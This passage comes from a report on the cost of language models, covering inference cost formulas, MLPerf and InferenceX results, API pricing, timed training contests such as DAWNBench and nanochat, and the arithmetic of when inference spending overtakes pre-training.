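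Changes to the software also had uneven effects. Converting the models to ONNX, a format for faster execution, improved latency and throughput by more than 20% with one request at a time, but by less with larger batches. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 nearly doubled the throughput of the largest model, which has 4.7 billion parameters, and at least halved its latency and energy use. OPUS gained some throughput, but its latency and energy use improved little.

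The organisers measured electricity with a meter on the server's power cables. Even when the largest model ran the GPU at full power, the GPU drew only a third of the machine's total, so GPU-hours are a poor guide to the energy used in inference. The organisers subtracted the machine's idle power, which makes the comparison between models fair but leaves out electricity that would appear on the bill.

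### Generating text one token at a time

BERT labels a text in one pass through its layers. A generative model, such as DeepSeek-V3, works in two stages. It first reads the prompt, and the GPU can process the prompt's tokens together because they are all available at the start. It then writes the answer one token at a time, with a full pass for each, because every new token depends on the one before. The software keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid recalculating them.

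The second stage is usually limited by memory. To produce one token, the GPU has to move every weight from its main memory to its arithmetic units, and it uses each weight for just one multiplication and one addition per request. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, describes the simplest case, a model on a single GPU with short texts, as follows:

time per token = the larger of
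(bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth) and
(2 × parameters × batch size ÷ peak speed)

The first term is the time to read the weights and the second is the time for the arithmetic. The GPU can do both at once, so the slower one determines the total time. Batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together, appears only in the second term, so extra requests add no time until the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights.

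Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100 GPU reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it needs 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights once. Generating each token for a single user requires reading all the weights, which limits that user to 209 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. Processing a prompt is much faster because the GPU can use one read of the weights for all the prompt's tokens. A 1,000-token prompt takes at least 16 milliseconds to process, while generating 1,000 tokens for one user takes at least 4.8 seconds.

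### Dollars per million tokens

The rental price and the throughput together give the cost of text:

dollars per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

Erdil assumes $2 an hour for an H100. At 209 tokens a second, the GPU produces about 754,000 tokens an hour, so a million cost $2.65. With more requests per batch, Erdil's formula gives these results for Llama 3 8B:

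| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 209 | $2.65 |
| 32 | 209 | 6,700 | $0.083 |
| 295 | 209 | 61,800 | $0.009 |
| 590 | 105 | 61,800 | $0.009 |

With a batch of 295 requests, reading the weights takes as long as doing the arithmetic. Erdil shows that this best batch size doesn't depend on the number of parameters. It equals the number of bytes per parameter times the peak arithmetic speed, divided by twice the memory bandwidth. Reducing the batch below this size raises the cost per token without giving users faster responses. Larger batches slow responses and are no cheaper per token.

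These costs are lower limits. The GPU never reaches its peak speed, and there may be too few requests to fill a batch. At the median on-demand price from November 2026, $3.92 an hour, every figure would nearly double. The formula also counts only the tokens the model generates, so it leaves out the time spent processing prompts.

Long texts raise the cost much further, because every request has its own key-value cache. For Llama 3 8B, the cache takes up 131 kilobytes per token, or about a gigabyte for a text of 8,000 tokens. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold the weights and the caches of about 61 such requests. The GPU has to read the weights and all the caches for each round of new tokens, which takes 24 milliseconds. Each user gets 42 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost 22 cents, about 24 times as much as with short texts and a full batch.

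Models like DeepSeek-V3, which send each token through only a few of their blocks, need large batches for a different reason. Different requests use different blocks. If each token uses one block in 32 at random, a batch of 32 requests needs about 64% of the blocks and a batch of 100 needs 96%. The GPUs then have to read nearly the whole model while doing little arithmetic per token, so it takes many requests to spread out the reading time.

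Peak speed is therefore a worse guide to a chip's value for inference than for training. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Li describes it in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

### The trade-off between speed and cost

A provider can serve each user faster by splitting the model across several GPUs, each of which reads only its own part of the weights. But the GPUs have to combine their partial results four times in every layer, and this takes longer as their number grows. Erdil adds this delay to the formula:

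extra time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√GPUs − 1)

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. By this formula, two H100s raise its top speed from 209 to about 400 tokens a second for each user, and eleven raise it to 966. After that, the delay grows faster than the reading time shrinks, and with 44 GPUs the speed would be back down to about 645. Larger models have lower limits and need more GPUs to reach them:

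| Model | H100s needed | Fastest speed for one user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM-540B | 79 | 86 |

Beyond that point, a customer can't get more speed from this hardware by paying more. Erdil derives a rule of thumb that the shortest possible time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The rule fits Google's best published times for its PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, which were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, respectively.

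In this simple version, the fastest setting costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Erdil calls this unrealistic because it assumes the connections between GPUs can carry unlimited data. The partial results the GPUs exchange grow with the batch, so a provider that wants high speed must use smaller batches than would be best on a single GPU. Fewer users then share the cost of reading the weights. Erdil's full model includes this limit, along with key-value caches and models that use only some of their blocks. It gives each language model a curve of cost against speed rather than a single cost, and two providers with equally good software can choose different points on it.

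### MLPerf

MLPerf Inference, a contest that the industry consortium MLCommons runs, measures the throughput of complete systems. Chip makers and other companies enter their own machines. In the offline test, a machine gets all the requests at once. In the server test, they arrive at random times and the machine has to meet limits on latency, and the interactive test has stricter limits. Nvidia listed these results, in tokens per second, from version 6.0 of April 2026:

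| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 2,494,310 | 1,046,150 |
| Server | 1,555,110 | 1,096,770 |
| Interactive | 250,634 | 677,199 |

According to StorageReview, the offline and server results for DeepSeek-R1 come from four GB300 NVL72 systems with 288 GPUs in total. They generated 8,660 tokens a second per GPU offline and 5,400 in the server test. At $7.99 an hour, the median on-demand price in November 2026 for the closely related B200, a million tokens would cost 26 cents offline and 41 cents in the server test, or 60% more because of the latency limits.

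The other rows need more care, because the results come from seven different entries. GPT-OSS-120B has a higher throughput in the server test than in the offline test, even though the offline test is easier. That would make little sense for one machine with the same settings. Comparing companies is harder still. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel entered different system sizes, models and tests, and that each highlighted the numbers that suited it.

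The latest MLPerf Inference round, version 6.1, came out in September 2026. AMD had the highest throughput on DeepSeek-R1 in the offline and server tests, using 512 of its MI355X GPUs, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Nvidia's largest entries had 288 GPUs, so AMD's total would have to be at least 78% higher to match Nvidia's throughput per GPU. A system with 72 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips was 95% faster than the GB300. Nvidia also improved its software, which raised throughput on its existing hardware to up to 1.6 times the version 6.0 level, so a cost per token can be out of date within six months even if the rental price stays the same.

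Version 6.1 of MLPerf Inference added tests for retrieving documents and for agents on small devices, but the benchmark still doesn't report costs. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) explains that buyers have to work out the cost per answer separately.

MLPerf Endpoints doesn't either. This newer contest tests a service over a network connection, as a customer would use it. Its software sends varying numbers of simultaneous requests and records the time to the first token, the total throughput and the speed for each user (MLCommons, 2026). Entrants must measure at least seven points, Nutanix reports, and the charts show only those. David Kanter, a co-founder of MLCommons, told the magazine that drawing smooth lines between the points could misstate performance by 20% to 30%.

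The first full version, from November 2026, shows how much the load matters. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) quotes two results for Vera Rubin:

| Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second in total | Tokens per second for each user | Time within which 90% of requests get a first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

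If the system costs the same to run in both cases, a token costs 61 times as much with five users as with 1,536, far more than the threefold range in Erdil's simple model. Nexithon Technologies recommends comparing systems by "goodput" per dollar, where goodput is throughput counting only requests that meet a chosen speed standard.

Nvidia (2026) used a standard like this to compare its own systems. Both ran Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, on the kind of requests that AI agents make, and each user had to get at least 50 tokens a second on average:

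| System | Chips | Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second in total | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin (provisional) | 32 | 1,024 | 41,414 | 101 kW |
| GB300 | 48 | 48 | 2,210 | 60 kW |

Nvidia reports more than ten times the throughput per kilowatt. The gap per chip is 28-fold, so at this speed Vera Rubin would be cheaper per token if it rented for less than 28 times as much per chip. In the September round, the gain was 95%, so it would have had to rent for less than about twice as much. The two comparisons used different models and requests, and the 50-token standard may disadvantage the GB300, which could handle only 48 requests at that speed.

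At $7.99 per GPU-hour, the GB300 system would cost about $384 an hour and generate 8 million tokens in that time, or $48 per million tokens. The cost is so high partly because the model processes far more tokens than it generates. In the test data, the typical agent's context grows from about 30,000 tokens at its first response to about 200,000 by its 300th.

### InferenceX

SemiAnalysis's benchmark InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, reports cost as well as latency and throughput, on pages such as *MiniMax M3.1 Flash Inference Benchmarks*. It tests many combinations of chip, model and software, and repeats the tests as the software changes. The throughput is measured, but the cost figures depend on an assumed hourly cost for each chip, so they are as uncertain as GPU prices.

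*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the third version, from August 2026, which runs continuously on more than 1,000 chips. These include Nvidia's H200, B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 and AMD's MI300X, MI325 and MI355X. Earlier versions used fixed-length requests, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. The third version adds recorded traffic from coding agents, with texts of up to a million tokens, from a dataset that cost over $3 million to build.

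An agent resends the conversation at every step with a little added, so the inference software can take more than 95% of the input from its key-value cache. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that leaves fewer than 5,000 to process. A test with new prompts of the same length would make the GPU process at least 20 times as many input tokens, and would favor chips with fast arithmetic over those with more memory for large caches.

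*The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports the best-documented dollar result. On Qwen 3.5 397B with 8-bit numbers, Google's TPUv7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300, which makes each token up to a third cheaper. The comparison used the older kind of request, but by the time SemiAnalysis first published it in September 2026, many TPU customers were already asking for results with agent traffic.

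Hart (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell Cuts AI Inference Costs 35x Per Token*, reports that better software cut the cost of running GPT-OSS-120B on Blackwell chips from 11 cents to 2 cents per million tokens within two months of launch. The 35-fold saving in the title is the largest that a GB300 system achieved over Nvidia's previous generation in InferenceX tests from early 2026. Hart also reports that a B200 produces up to 4.5 times as many tokens per dollar as an H100. These maximum figures each apply at one serving speed, and a service that runs faster or slower may save much less.

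### API prices

Most users never rent a GPU and instead buy tokens through an API, a connection to a model that a provider runs. The price per million tokens resembles the results above, but it is what the provider charges, which can be well above or below what the provider spends. The price may include profit, salaries and idle machines, or a discount to win customers, as in the price war of 2026.

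Erdil compared the simple model with prices from 2024, when the provider Fireworks offered Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second for 20 cents per million tokens. Erdil concluded that providers were charging less than twice their GPU rent. That conclusion depends on how much traffic they had, which an outsider can't tell from the price alone. Erdil allowed for limited demand, which keeps batches small. With unlimited demand and short texts, the same formula gives 400 tokens a second on two H100s for about one cent per million, and the 20-cent price would be about 20 times the rent.

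Two providers may sell different things under the same model name. They can store the weights with fewer bits or limit the length of answers to save money, and sometimes their software has bugs. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) tested 103 services that offer six open-weight models and compared each with a copy that Artificial Analysis ran itself. 24 of the 103 scored significantly lower than that copy on a combined measure of tool use, scientific questions and recall from long texts. HULK's fixed cut-off scores would help here, because a price per token is of little use unless the service reaches the accuracy the buyer needs.

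## Timed contests to pre-train to a fixed target

Under HULK's rule for timing pre-training, the tester fine-tunes a copy of the model after every thousand steps and stops timing when a copy passes the cut-offs on all three tasks. The model's time and cost include only the pre-training up to that point, not the fine-tuning of the copies. Zhou and colleagues did not apply this rule to their own baselines.

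Under this rule, HULK's pre-training table would give no price for BERT-Base, because it never reached 85% on MNLI, and probably a much lower price for RoBERTa-Large. The price of a complete run depends on both how fast the model learns and when its developers decided to stop. Measuring the time to reach the cut-offs would remove the effect of the developers' decision, and nobody would have to guess whether a paper's "TPUs" were chips or devices.

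### What HULK's rule would cost

BERT-Large trained for a million steps, so there are up to 1,000 copies to test. The finished model needed 9,289 seconds of fine-tuning to pass all three tasks. If every copy took that long, the tests would take 2,580 hours and cost about $7,900 at HULK's V100 price, more than the $6,912 for pre-training. Copies that fail take longer, because testing stops only after five passes through the training data. Judging by Wang and colleagues' timings for BERT-Base, five passes through MNLI would take BERT-Large about nine hours, so 1,000 failures would cost about $28,000. RoBERTa-Large's 100,000 steps give only 100 copies, and testing them would add at most 4% to the price of pre-training.

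A tester could avoid most of this expense by saving the copies and running a binary search. Fine-tuning the middle copy shows which half contains the first one to pass, and the tester then repeats the step on that half. Ten tests are enough for 1,000 copies and would cost less than $300. The search assumes that a later copy never does worse than an earlier one. This assumption can fail near the cut-off because scores vary by chance. Chance also affects HULK's original rule, since with a new test every thousand steps, one lucky score can end the timing early.

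HULK's rule would also overstate the time needed by someone who planned a shorter run from the start. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the finished model, and a copy from the middle of a long run hasn't had this benefit.

Pre-training would have been the largest expense. The developers had released their finished models but not copies saved every thousand steps, so Zhou and colleagues would have had to start again from raw text. The nine prices in HULK's table add up to $291,591, nearly six times the $50,000 grant that led to the project. Stopping at the cut-offs would have saved part of that, but probably not enough to keep the total within the grant.

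### DAWNBench

The idea of timing how long a model takes to reach a fixed score came from *DAWNBench*, a contest that Stanford DAWN researchers started in 2017. It had two image-labelling tasks and one language task, SQuAD, in which the model answers questions about a passage of text. Entrants competed on training time, training cost, the time to process one example and the cost of processing 10,000. Cost meant the rent for public cloud machines.

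On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a model had to include the right label among its five best guesses 93% of the time. In September 2018 the fastest entry took 18 minutes. When the contest closed in March 2020, a team from Alibaba led the rankings for both training time and training cost. It reached the target in 2 minutes 38 seconds for $14.42 with sixteen machines, and for $7.43 with one. If the hourly price per machine was the same for both entries, the single machine took about 22 minutes. On that assumption, using sixteen machines instead of one made training about eight times as fast, saving about 19 minutes, and nearly doubled the cost.

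The SQuAD results show a similar trade-off. The cheapest model reached the target, an F1 of 75, in 57 minutes for 57 cents. The fastest took 19 minutes on a gaming card, but it does not appear in the cost ranking, which covers only cloud machines.

The organisers later analysed the entries and found that the time to reach the target varied little between repeated runs, and that models tuned for speed did nearly as well on new data as models trained in the usual way. Both findings support timing to a target, but they come mainly from image classifiers, and random variation has been a bigger problem in recent language-model contests.

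Zhou and colleagues criticised DAWNBench for having only one language task and for not separating fine-tuning from the rest of training. In response, they gave HULK three tasks and three phases.

### MLPerf Training

Stanford DAWN stopped taking entries on 27 March 2020 to concentrate on MLPerf, which its researchers had helped to create. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* measures how fast a system trains a model to a target quality. In the main "closed" division, everyone trains the same model on the same data, so differences in time come from the hardware and software. Entrants run each test several times, and the published time is an average that leaves out the fastest and slowest runs.

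Zhou and colleagues had the same complaint about MLPerf, that it did not separate the phases of training. It now has separate tests for pre-training and fine-tuning. Nvidia lists its fastest times from version 6.0, published in June 2026. MLCommons does not publish prices with the results, so the last column uses $7.99 per GPU-hour, the median on-demand price of a B200 in November 2026, as a stand-in for the closely related chips in these systems:

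| Test | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, pre-training | 8,192 | 7.07 | 965 | $7,700 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B, pre-training | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 | $2,200 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pre-training | 1,024 | 4.46 | 76 | $610 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, pre-training | 512 | 7.43 | 63 | $510 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning with LoRA | 512 | 0.40 | 3.4 | $27 |

None of these times covers a complete pre-training run. DeepSeek's own pre-training took 2,664,000 GPU-hours on older chips, thousands of times more than the 276 GPU-hours in this test. The costs are also theoretical, because nobody can rent 8,192 GPUs for two minutes.

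The latest round, version 6.1, came out on 16 November 2026. According to Nvidia (2026), its new Vera Rubin system trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 4.14 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, compared with 8.03 minutes for the same number of GB300s. On the other six tests, Vera Rubin was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast per GPU. Vera Rubin would save money on these jobs only if its hourly price per GPU was less than 1.4 to 2 times that of a GB300, depending on the model.

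Larger clusters finish sooner but can cost more, as in DAWNBench. The 1,024 GB300s used 137 GPU-hours, while the 8,192 in the June round used 276. With eight times as many GPUs, training was four times as fast, so the cost doubled from about $1,100 to $2,200. Software changes between the rounds may explain some of the difference. The added cost is much lower for smaller clusters. Nvidia reports more than 97% efficiency when Vera Rubin goes from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, so training is nearly four times as fast and costs about 3% more.

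The tests also change often, which makes it hard to follow costs over the years. MLCommons (2026) added two tests in June. In November the Llama 3.1 405B test was gone, and there was a new test for reinforcement learning.

### nanochat's "time to GPT-2"

In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy started a leaderboard for nanochat, his small open-source program for training a chatbot. Entrants can change the model, unlike in MLPerf's closed division, but they can't change the machine. Every entry runs on one node of eight H100s, which rents for about $24 an hour according to nanochat.

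The target is GPT-2's score of 0.256525 on CORE, which combines 22 tests, many of them multiple-choice. Contributors may change the model's design, the training method, the number format and the data. They choose the length of a run in advance by setting the number of training tokens per parameter, which avoids the problem of testing half-finished copies. The time includes only the training steps, so the costs below leave out testing and machine setup, and the actual bill is a little higher.

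nanochat's *Leaderboard* describes five records:

| Date (2026) | Hours | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | First entry |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit numbers |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | Batch size doubled to a million tokens |
| 3 March | 2.02 | $48 | New training data |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by an AI agent |

The new data gave by far the largest gain, 0.74 of the 1.24 hours saved between January and 9 March, or 60%. Karpathy had tried three other datasets, all with worse results, before a contributor suggested Nvidia's ClimbMix. With ClimbMix, a model with 24 layers could reach the target, while the previous two records had needed 26.

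Switching to 8-bit numbers made each training step slightly less useful but much faster. Karpathy also moved from 24 layers to 26 and trained on fewer tokens, so the gain of about 4% isn't due to the number format alone. Doubling the batch size saved another 5%, about half from processing each token faster and the rest from using 3% fewer tokens.

Chance is a bigger problem here than in DAWNBench. Karpathy repeated the 2.02-hour run seven times, and three of the seven models missed the target. He accepted the record because the average score was 0.25714, just above GPT-2's. But the margin is 0.0006 and the standard error of the average is about 0.002, so seven runs are too few to establish that the method reaches the target on average. Without the best run, the average would have been 0.2554, below the target.

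The 1.80-hour record clears the target by a much safer margin, with an average CORE score of 0.2690 over five runs. Karpathy could probably have made the run shorter, but he also wanted to beat the previous record's validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on. Validation loss is less noisy than CORE, and it also supports the two small gains from February, since both models had a lower loss than the January model on the same data.

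### The 600-fold fall since 2019

Karpathy's comparison with the original GPT-2 became better known than the leaderboard. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) reports that the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell 600-fold, from about $43,000 to $73, or 2.5-fold a year. Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, and thinks the true rate is higher. With the March record of $43, the fall would be 1,000-fold. Both ratios assume that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 four-chip devices, as it probably did.

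Some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. Google rated a four-chip TPU v3 device, which cost $8 an hour, at 420 trillion operations per second. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion and costs $3 an hour by nanochat's figures, so a dollar buys about six times as much peak speed. This leaves a factor of nearly 100 unexplained.

Most of the rest comes from doing fewer operations. Karpathy's January run took 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which works out at 50% utilisation. OpenAI never published the total for GPT-2, but if its TPUs reached 30% to 50% of their peak speed, they completed 2.4 to 4.1 × 10²¹ operations in a week, 56 to 94 times as many as Karpathy's run. Any remaining difference is due to the better utilisation of the H100s.

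The size of the fall also depends on the price of an H100. At the median on-demand price in November 2026, $3.92 an hour, the January run would have cost $95, and the fall would be 450-fold. By nanochat's estimate, the two-hour run would cost around $15 on interruptible machines, which are discounted. OpenAI's run would have cost about $12,900 on preemptible TPUs, which are also discounted, so the fall would be 860-fold. Dividing OpenAI's full price of $43,000 by the discounted $15 would overstate the fall, at almost 2,900-fold.

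The 2.5-fold yearly rate is an average between two dates, and the cost did not fall smoothly. When nanochat came out in October 2025, a run of about 12 hours on the same $24-an-hour node slightly beat GPT-2, according to Willison's *nanochat*. That run cost about $288, compared with $73 less than four months later and $43 by March. The hardware and hourly price did not change, so this nearly sevenfold fall came entirely from methods and data.

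The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because CORE did not exist in 2019. OpenAI could not have aimed for a score of 0.2565 or stopped training once it got there, and GPT-2 may have passed that score long before the end of its week of training. Karpathy's models train for just long enough to pass. Their first dataset, FineWeb-Edu, consists of web pages selected for educational value, which probably helps more with exam-style questions than with other kinds of text. The $73 also excludes what other people paid to filter that data.

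Other estimates of the gap since 2019 vary widely. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, cites one of about 75-fold in cost and another of 707-fold in training time on fixed hardware. In both analyses, the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, this is a 27- to 41-fold reduction, less than the 56- to 94-fold one above. This could be partly because OpenAI had no reason to stop early, although both ranges are rough.

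The 600-fold figure is a reasonable estimate of how much cheaper it has become to match GPT-2 on this score, but it can't be used to predict the cost of other models. The largest training runs became more expensive over the same years because their developers spent the savings on bigger models.

### Training to the test

Contestants look for methods that suit the target, but nanochat's rules let Karpathy reject a method that helps only one model reach one score. A change must also work for smaller and larger models, and he may reject one that is too obscure or complicates the code too much, even if it is faster. The decision depends on his judgement.

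Many of nanochat's methods came from an older contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, which started in May 2024. The speedrun also uses eight H100s, but its target is a validation loss of 3.28 on a set of web pages. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 27. METR counted 77 records by March 2026, which brought the time down from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. At $24 an hour, the cost fell from $18 to 57 cents.

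METR classified the records by where their ideas came from. Methods taken directly from existing papers and software gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted methods another 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. The early progress therefore came mostly from catching up with published research. But one invention, the Muon training method, was later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2, so the contest's methods are not all limited to small models.

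In October 2026 the time to reach the target fell from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) used the node's idle processors to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model gets the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some famous passages, including parts of *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, the hints reduced the loss from 3.4–4.6 to less than 0.2.

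The run would cost about 4 cents, but unlike the earlier models, this one needs the table kept and hints looked up whenever it runs to give the same predictions. The method moves some of the work from pre-training to inference, which doesn't count in the contest. Brunborg lists an earlier record that saved a quarter of a second by ruling out impossible tokens during validation. Neither change breaks a limit on training time, but both show why a buyer would also need to know the inference cost.

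Speedrun organisers guard against lucky runs by requiring a record to pass a statistical threshold before it counts (Bakouch, 2026, *the era of (auto) research*). This is stricter than accepting an average just above the target, as nanochat did in March.

### Trial runs

The statistical rule accounts for luck but not for the cost of finding a record. METR warns that the public history includes only the ideas that worked, and that nobody knows how many attempts failed first or how much computation those used. The record times are correct for anyone who copies the winning method, but they are a poor guide to the cost of developing it.

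nanochat's 1.80-hour record gives some idea of the scale. An AI agent tried about 700 changes on a small 12-layer model and found about 20 that also helped the larger one, Latent Space reports. Karpathy says that the small model trains in around five minutes on the same node. If each change needed one such run, the search took 58 hours and cost $1,400. It cut the cost of a GPT-2 run by $5.28, so someone would have to train about 265 of them to get the money back. The search could pay off much sooner if the same changes worked on expensive models.

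The AI company Prime Intellect ran a more intensive search, using agents on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. It took about 10,000 runs and 14,000 H200 hours to reduce the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. At the median on-demand price in November 2026, $4.61 an hour, the search would have cost about $65,000 for a 2% improvement. Around 5% of the runs went into removing unnecessary parts of the method, and one especially thorough round saved about 20 steps.

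## When inference overtakes pre-training: the arithmetic

The total cost of a language model depends on how many times each stage is run as well as the cost per run. In HULK's figures, one pre-training run costs far more than one fine-tuning run, which in turn costs far more than one inference. These comparisons alone don't show that pre-training accounts for most of the total.

That conclusion needs another premise, about how often each phase happens. Zhou and colleagues note that pre-training happens "once for all", while developers repeat fine-tuning as their data change and applications call inference "numerous times". They take this as a reason to measure the phases separately and don't claim that any of them dominates. (They also put the typical cost of pre-training at "hundreds of dollars", although eight of the nine prices in their own table are above $1,700.)

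The total over a model's life is:

total = P + n × F + m × I

If pre-training costs P and each inference costs I, then m inferences cost m × I. Inference overtakes pre-training when m × I exceeds P, so the break-even volume is P ÷ I inferences.

### BERT-Large at HULK's prices

HULK puts the cost of pre-training BERT-Large at $6,912. At its V100 price of $3.06 an hour, one fine-tuning run on MNLI would cost $7.74 and one inference would cost $0.00000725. The last two costs are probably slightly high because the timings come from a card slower than the V100.

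Pre-training therefore costs as much as 893 fine-tuning runs or 953 million inferences. The 100 million inferences of the game AI Dungeon would cost $725, about a tenth as much as pre-training.

But AI Dungeon generates text, which takes one pass through the model per token. If a typical reply had 50 tokens and each pass cost as much as one BERT-Large inference, 100 million replies would cost about $36,000, five times the cost of pre-training. A break-even volume therefore means little without a definition of one inference.

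The volume also varies widely between models of similar size. The table below uses the prices of the longer pre-training runs for XLNet and RoBERTa, because those runs produced the released models:

| Model | Pre-training | One fine-tuning run on MNLI | A million inferences | Fine-tuning runs to break even | Inferences to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | $6,912 | $7.74 | $7.25 | 893 | 953 million |
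| XLNet-Large | $135,168 | $0.80 | $12.98 | 169,000 | 10.4 billion |
| RoBERTa-Large | $376,013 | $0.34 | $7.40 | 1.1 million | 51 billion |

RoBERTa-Large needs 53 times as many inferences as BERT-Large before inference has cost as much as pre-training. An inference costs about the same with either model, but pre-training RoBERTa-Large cost far more because its developers trained it for much longer.

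These volumes apply only if the GPU is always busy. At one request a second, the rent for a V100 would reach $6,912 after 94 days and just 8.1 million inferences.

### Break-even in energy and carbon

Measurements of energy and carbon avoid the problem of rental prices. By the energy figures of Wang and colleagues for BERT-Base, the break-even volume for MNLI is about 500 million inferences. (One of their tables prints ten times as much energy per MNLI inference as another, but the lower figure is close to their result for RTE, a similar task with longer inputs.)

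*Power Hungry Processing* (2023) compares training and inference energy for four BLOOMz text generators. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) uses published carbon figures to make a similar calculation for the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) studies the OLMo models, which have up to 13 billion active parameters.

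| Model | Measure | Inferences to match training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Energy | About 500 million |
| BLOOMz, four sizes | Energy, including fine-tuning | 205 to 593 million |
| BLOOM | Carbon | 137 million |
| OLMo | Energy, carbon and water | A few billion in some scenarios |

A service handling ten million requests a day would reach the BLOOMz volumes in three to nine weeks, but a research model that few people use may never reach them. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that training outweighed inference for BLOOM, an example others have cited, only because the model was used so little.

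Within the BLOOMz family, the break-even number of inferences rises with model size. Training the largest of the four models took 4.9 times as much energy as training the smallest, but each inference took only 1.9 times as much.

Training a text generator takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and inference takes about two. Inference has therefore used as many operations as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it would reach that point after processing about 44 trillion.

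By this rule, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens, would have to process 12 trillion tokens at inference to match its pre-training. That is about 27 billion chat requests of some 450 tokens each, the length Morrison and colleagues tested. Their estimate of a few billion requests is much lower, probably because a GPU uses more energy per operation when it generates text than when it trains. A real service might reach that point even sooner, because they excluded the energy needed to keep the model in memory between requests.

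### Who pays for which part

Suppose a company fine-tunes BERT-Large every week for a year on a dataset like MNLI and runs 100 million inferences. At HULK's prices, fine-tuning costs $403 and inference $725. If the company had also pre-trained the model, the total would be $8,040, 86% of it for pre-training. If it downloaded Google's free weights instead, it would pay $1,128, 64% of it for inference.

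Fine-tuning costs also add up when many teams reuse a model. If 893 teams each download BERT-Large and fine-tune it once on a task like MNLI, together they spend as much as it cost to pre-train the model, not counting inference.

In *Building Large-Scale English—Romanian Literary Translation Resources with Open Models*, Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2026) translated three million short English fables into Romanian. They started from Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, so they paid nothing for pre-training. Fine-tuning the 12-billion-parameter version took two hours on one H100 and cost $2.70, at $1.35 per GPU-hour. The translations took about 31 hours on eight H100s and cost $335, so inference made up 99% of the GPU bill.

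Nadăș and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 fables that OpenAI's o3 model had translated. At the prices and text lengths in their paper, the translations would have cost about $120, or 45 times as much as the fine-tuning run.

They also estimated that translating all three million fables through an API, at August 2025 prices, would have cost about $2,700 with GPT-4.1-mini and about $24,300 with o3. The o3 figure includes $10,800 for reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. API customers aren't billed separately for pre-training, but the provider has to recover that cost, and the price per token may include part of it.

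The fine-tuned model costs about $0.0008 less per fable than GPT-4.1-mini, so the savings cover the $124 spent on examples and fine-tuning after about 158,000 fables. An AI judge gave the two models similar quality scores.

This leaves out the researchers' time, which could easily be the largest expense. *The economic trade-offs of large language models* (2023), a case study of customer service, budgets $100 for training a model and $50,000 for the labour to develop it. If labour added $50,000, the Romanian model would need to translate about 64 million fables before it became cheaper than GPT-4.1-mini.

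### Paying more for training to save on inference

P, F and I depend on one another, because developers can often spend more on training to make each inference cheaper. Jungo and An provide a small example from their work on Swiss legal translation. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model in two ways, with and without letting it reason before it translated, and then tested both versions with reasoning switched on:

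| | Fine-tuned without reasoning | Fine-tuned with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning cost | $4.54 | $11.61 |
| Cost of translating 18,100 sentences | $1.03 | $0.28 |
| Tokens generated | 20.7 million | 6.3 million |

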